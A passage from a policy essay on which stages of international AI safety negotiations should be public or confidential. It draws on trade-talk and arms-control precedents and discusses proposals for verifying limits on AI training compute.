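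The law does leave room for cooperation. Sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw doesn't raise prices or keep a product off the market, so it is much easier to defend than a joint delay. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Testing each other's models is easier to defend than a joint delay but harder than sharing warnings, because the testers may learn about a rival's unreleased product.

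American companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan before they carry it out. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential business details. Companies that do this can negotiate in private, but they have to show officials what they agreed, and the public usually learns what it was.

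## Which parts of an AI safety negotiation should be closed, and which open?

Two AI companies can negotiate an agreement in private and ask the Justice Department to review it, so that someone outside the negotiation reads the result. Governments could similarly negotiate in private but open the text to outsiders while it can still be changed. The table gives a recommendation for each stage and the main support for it.

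| Stage | Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Publish the aims, but not the least the government would accept | Reasoning |
| Exploratory talks | Closed, and secret if necessary | A few cases, such as the Oman talks with Iran |
| Exchange of offers | Closed, with a public log of company contacts | Evidence that audiences change how people bargain, but only reasoning for the log |
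| Drafting | Publish at least one complete draft before signature | A few cases, such as ACTA and the EU code |
| Approval | Publish the whole text apart from narrow technical annexes | Surveys on public support, and reasoning |
| Implementation | Publish results, but keep raw data confidential | Arms control practice, which nobody has compared with fuller openness |

Nobody has run an experiment on real treaty talks, so even the better-supported recommendations depend partly on judgment, and the time limits suggested below depend on it entirely.

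### Good and weak reasons for secrecy

Dangerous technical details should stay secret. If testers find a way to make a model help design a biological weapon, publishing the method would help anyone who wants such a weapon, and the danger could last for years. Negotiators may also learn how a company guards its models against theft, and that should stay secret too. Offers still under negotiation should be confidential, but only until the parties settle the issue.

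Avoiding embarrassment is a weak reason for secrecy, and so is protecting the advantage of firms already in the talks. A company that has read a draft benefits if its rivals haven't, and it can always claim that the draft is commercially sensitive. Officials can test a request for secrecy by asking whom disclosure would harm, and for how long.

In January 2015 Emily O'Reilly, who investigated complaints about EU institutions as European Ombudsman, set out a stricter version of this test for TTIP. The European Commission had to give specific reasons for withholding a document, based on its content and the state of the talks. It should consider a reasoned American objection, but it could not withhold a document just because releasing it would displease the United States, since that would give the United States a veto over what Europeans could read. ACTA's negotiators had given each other that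 veto by agreeing to publish documents only if every party consented. O'Reilly also wanted the Commission to list every withheld document with an explanation.

The Commission's record suggests that it could safely have published much more without waiting for requests. Over two years, it assessed 807 TTIP documents that people had requested and released all or part of 520 of them.

### From the mandate to the offers

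A mandate is the set of instructions a government gives its negotiators. Publishing it shows outsiders what the government wants and what it has left out. If a mandate for AI talks mentioned only publicly released models, researchers could ask about companies' internal models before negotiators had traded the subject away.

The main risk of publishing a negotiating mandate is that the other side learns the least a government would accept and offers only that. A published number can also be hard to retreat from. The mandate could therefore describe a result, such as a good chance of detecting a secret training run within a month, and let the negotiators decide the number of inspections. The mandate will fail if it is so vague that any agreement would satisfy it.

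The European Ombudsman (2014) called for the EU to publish its TTIP negotiating mandate, while accepting that negotiators needed some confidentiality. The EU published the mandate that October. The talks continued but later failed, so they are only weak evidence that publishing a mandate is harmless.

Publicizing exploratory talks would mainly reveal that two governments are talking. Hardliners could then try to stop them, and a government that only wanted to ask a question might look as if it had already conceded. But Kissinger's confusion over Soviet submarines shows the danger of letting a few people settle terms in secret. Secret talks should therefore produce only an agenda and leave the terms to a delegation that includes experts. A time limit, perhaps six months, would keep them from becoming the whole negotiation.

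Governments that exchange offers in public reveal what they would give up. The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, published European proposals for TTIP's rules but said that tariffs and quotas needed "a certain secrecy", according to *EU Ombudsman Seeks More Trade Talk Transparency* (2015). A government negotiating AI safety might offer looser chip controls in return for a lower limit on training. If the offer were public, chip companies could lobby against it before the other side replied.

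Negotiators can reduce the chance of a sell-out, which had to stay below 4/9 in the worked example of posturing, without opening the talks.

Cleared reviewers could read the offers and drafts in confidence. They should have opposing interests, unlike the advisers in American trade policy, who are mostly corporate. If all the reviewers came from large AI developers, they might notice an exemption that helps large developers but would have no reason to object to it. A better panel would add small developers, safety researchers and civil liberties lawyers. Reviewers may still grow loyal to the negotiators, and they can't warn anyone outside the negotiation. Letting each reviewer publish a short dissent alongside the final text would partly solve the second problem.

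Governments can also publish a log of their contacts with companies. From December 2014, the European Commission disclosed its most senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. O'Reilly wanted it to disclose ordinary negotiators' meetings too, along with the names of everyone present, the agendas and the records. A log shows who had access but not what they gained. It would also leave out informal conversations, like the chat at a social occasion that gave large banks their early start on Basel II.

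Releasing records of the talks after a fixed delay may discourage officials from doing favors they would be ashamed of. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that it also makes participants ask fewer questions, and perhaps move their real discussions elsewhere. The release comes too late to correct the agreement's terms, and the Fed's five-year delay is a very long time in AI. Two years might suit the political record, with a longer delay for dangerous technical details. Governments should set the release date in advance, because officials who choose it later can keep postponing it.

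### Drafting, approval and implementation

A public draft lets outsiders look for a harmless-sounding clause that fits only one company. People who aren't in the talks, such as small developers, legislators and other governments, gain the most. Companies that want weaker terms also gain, and they may send most of the replies, as banks did in the Basel consultations. Negotiators can protect the bargaining by publishing one combined text without saying who proposed each clause.

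O'Reilly wanted the public to see TTIP's combined texts before the deal was final, so that negotiators would learn of problems in time to fix them. According to the European Ombudsman's report on her consultation, some respondents thought the Commission had already been too open and was putting the talks at risk.

Negotiators should publish the full draft, because the officials who write a summary choose what to leave out. Corporate Europe Observatory (2014), a campaign group, complained that official descriptions of the TTIP trade talks were "misleading on key points". Even a full draft may not help if it is published when nobody is willing to change it, so negotiators should release it before their leaders announce a deal and answer the main objections in writing.

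When legislators decide whether to approve an agreement, they need the whole text, including any document on how to interpret it. Some details, such as the exact questions in a safety test, can go in a confidential annex. But an annex could make the public text meaningless. For instance, a treaty could require every model to pass an "approved" test, and the test approved in the annex could be one that every model passes. The public text should therefore state what each annex covers, why it is secret, and that no annex can change whom the agreement binds or how strict it is. Legislators with security clearance should be able to read the annexes with help from independent experts.

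Once the agreement is in force, openness would reveal whether the parties comply. But raw inspection data could expose a company's methods or security weaknesses, so inspectors should keep it confidential, as the United States and Russia did with their lists of missiles. The public needs to know how many inspections took place, whether anyone refused one, and what happened after a violation. Governments may want time to correct a minor breach quietly, and a disclosure deadline of perhaps 60 days would allow that.

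### A warning channel for AI incidents

A warning channel is the easiest AI agreement to negotiate in private because each side gives up little. Private talks may even be part of the benefit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

The finished text should be public. It should define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, and specify what companies must first tell their own government. The September announcement did not settle any of these points.

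The alerts that the two governments send each other about AI incidents should be confidential at first, since they may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. If alerts were public, a government might also withhold them for fear of headlines, and the other government could then infer very little from not receiving one. The two governments could publish a yearly count of alerts and describe each incident once they have fixed the flaw. If people need to protect themselves immediately, that need should override the secrecy.

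### A standard for testing models before release

The United States and China plan to exchange testing methods, but the exchange wouldn't oblige anyone to use them. If it led to a binding standard, the two sides would have to agree on a pass mark, and companies would have a strong reason to want a low one.

Specialists should be free to compare tests in closed meetings, where they can ask naive questions and admit that a test has failed. They should also keep the exact test questions secret. But the public should see what danger each test measures, the pass mark, any exemptions, and what happens to a model that fails. Testers could publish old test questions after replacing them, so outsiders could judge whether the test was demanding.

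Tests can miss problems that people inside a company would notice. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), one of the principles for AI legislation that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Such evaluators would see many trade secrets and would depend on their hosts' goodwill. They could keep the details confidential, as long as they could publish their overall judgment without the company's permission.

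### A verified limit on training

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical checks on compliance. Strong reasons for lasting secrecy apply only to the technical checks. Companies can't obey rules they haven't read, and governments have little reason to trust an institution whose powers are hidden.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans because it fears such AI would cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

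The treaty would also confine large groups of AI chips to monitored facilities. The limit outside them would be the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach the banned level in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or about two years. They would pass 10²² operations in about a week. The limit on chips would therefore make it slow to carry out a banned run in secret, but it would do little to stop a smaller run that its developer had failed to report.

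Before a training run that needs approval, the developer's government would show the training code and data to the treaty's technical body, whose staff would examine them under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could not take any data away. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments.

These rules would make it hard for the United States and China to deceive each other, at some risk to companies' secrets. They would do less to protect everybody else if both governments wanted to overlook something. Neither the article on training nor the one on inspections requires a public report. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of being ordered to, but every member of a council would have to consent to the order, and the council would begin with only the United States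 and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The council should have to publish each request and how its members voted, perhaps after 90 days, so that a government at least faces political consequences for a veto.

The next table applies the stages to a treaty of this kind.

| Stage | Negotiators and inspectors | Cleared reviewers and legislators | AI companies and the public |
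|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Full instructions | Full instructions | Aims, including which dangers the limit should prevent |
| Exploratory talks | Everything | That the talks exist | Nothing, for up to six months |
| Exchange of offers | Everything | Current offers | Subjects, dates and company contacts |
| Drafting | Everything | Full draft and annexes | Full draft without the confidential annexes, for at least 30 days before signature |
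| Approval | Everything | Final text and annexes | Final text, the reason for each annex, and reviewers' dissents |
| Implementation | Training code, chip records and whistleblowers' evidence | Inspection reports | Inspections, refusals, violations and changes to the limits |

AI companies share a column with the public because O'Reilly's rule for TTIP seems right for AI too. Under that rule, officials who release a document to some outside parties should release it to everyone. Negotiators will still need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can ask the companies questions without giving them the draft.

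### Checking the limit without giving everything away

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that known AI chips are doing what their owners declare, and they must make sure that nobody is hiding others. Baker and colleagues describe six methods:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
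- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

The last three could provide some assurance fairly soon, while the hardware needs much more research. Inspectors can also visit data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these inspections as usable now, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

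Each method needs a different amount of secrecy. Inspectors should protect whistleblowers' names permanently, but need to hide the location of a surprise inspection only until they arrive. The designs of monitoring devices should be as open as possible, since neither country will trust one it can't examine. Baker and colleagues recommend open-source designs for some of the chips' security features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. It doesn't address how to find undeclared chips.

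In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes secret data centers as the hardest problem. He cites a finding that about half the innovations used in two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s, well within the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars to cheat. A detailed public plan for finding hidden chips would help them hide chips better, so intelligence methods are a good candidate for a confidential annex.

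Scher also suggests having an AI system review a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see the rest of the code. But someone would have to check that the reviewing system was reliable and that the company had not tampered with it. Publishing the system's error rate on sample code would not reveal any company's secrets.

### A public limit on the pace of research

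*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. Companies would keep detailed logs private but publish the overall split, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check it. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had counted as not improving capabilities. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by about a year.

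This divides public from private information unusually well, because the public number is simple and the logs behind it are sensitive. But the company would first classify its own research, as the banks measured their own risks. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, and think extra measures could cut the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The definition of capabilities research therefore has to be public, along with any disagreement the auditor couldn't resolve.

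Either kind of limit will need to change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and would no longer need approval. Their draft therefore also restricts research, and lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days. Extending a change would need the council's approval. The technical body should publish every change, because raising a threshold could weaken the treaty without many people noticing, as lowering a risk weight weakened Basel.

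Companies will also want to know when the limit ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit. He warns that companies would work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose. Experts could debate the conditions in private but should publish them, with reasons, so that critics can point out when a company has met a condition's wording without reducing the danger. Finke would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest frontier data center took to build.

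### What if the secrets leak?

The European Commission complained of a "steady stream of leaks" from the TTIP talks, and drafts of ACTA and the TPP also leaked. If drafts leak anyway, trying to keep them secret may seem pointless.

The risk of a leak depends on how many people know a secret and for how long. If each person who knows it had a 2% chance of leaking it in any month, to use an invented figure, five people would have about an 82% chance of keeping it for two months. Twenty people would have less than a 1% chance of keeping it for a year. The Oman talks, which few people knew about, stayed out of the news for months.

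Leaks are therefore a good reason to keep fewer secrets, and for less time. Negotiators should assume that a draft read by dozens of officials will leak, and plan to publish it themselves. Governments can recover from a leaked offer but can't take back leaked instructions for misusing a model, so negotiators should also keep dangerous technical details out of their papers altogether.

### Is there time to consult anyone?

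Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026. If he is right, a long consultation could produce good rules for models that are already obsolete, or delay a limit until it is too late.

But consultation doesn't have to take long. A month is less than 2% of the life of a five-year agreement. The EU's code took about eight months from first draft to final text, and four of those months came after the final public draft. Publishing the draft of the White House framework while companies were commenting on it would have added little or no delay.

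In an emergency, even a month may be too long to wait, because the first weeks of a limit could matter most. Governments could act first and consult afterward, with a temporary rule that expires unless they publish it and legislators approve it. The 30-day changes in Scher and colleagues' draft work somewhat like this, except that the approval comes from the council.

Domestic regulation could also give negotiators more time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) goes further and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Legislators could debate a domestic law in public while diplomats met in private.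 If the law passed, it would give the public some protection even if the talks failed, and negotiators would have less reason to accept a weak agreement in secret.
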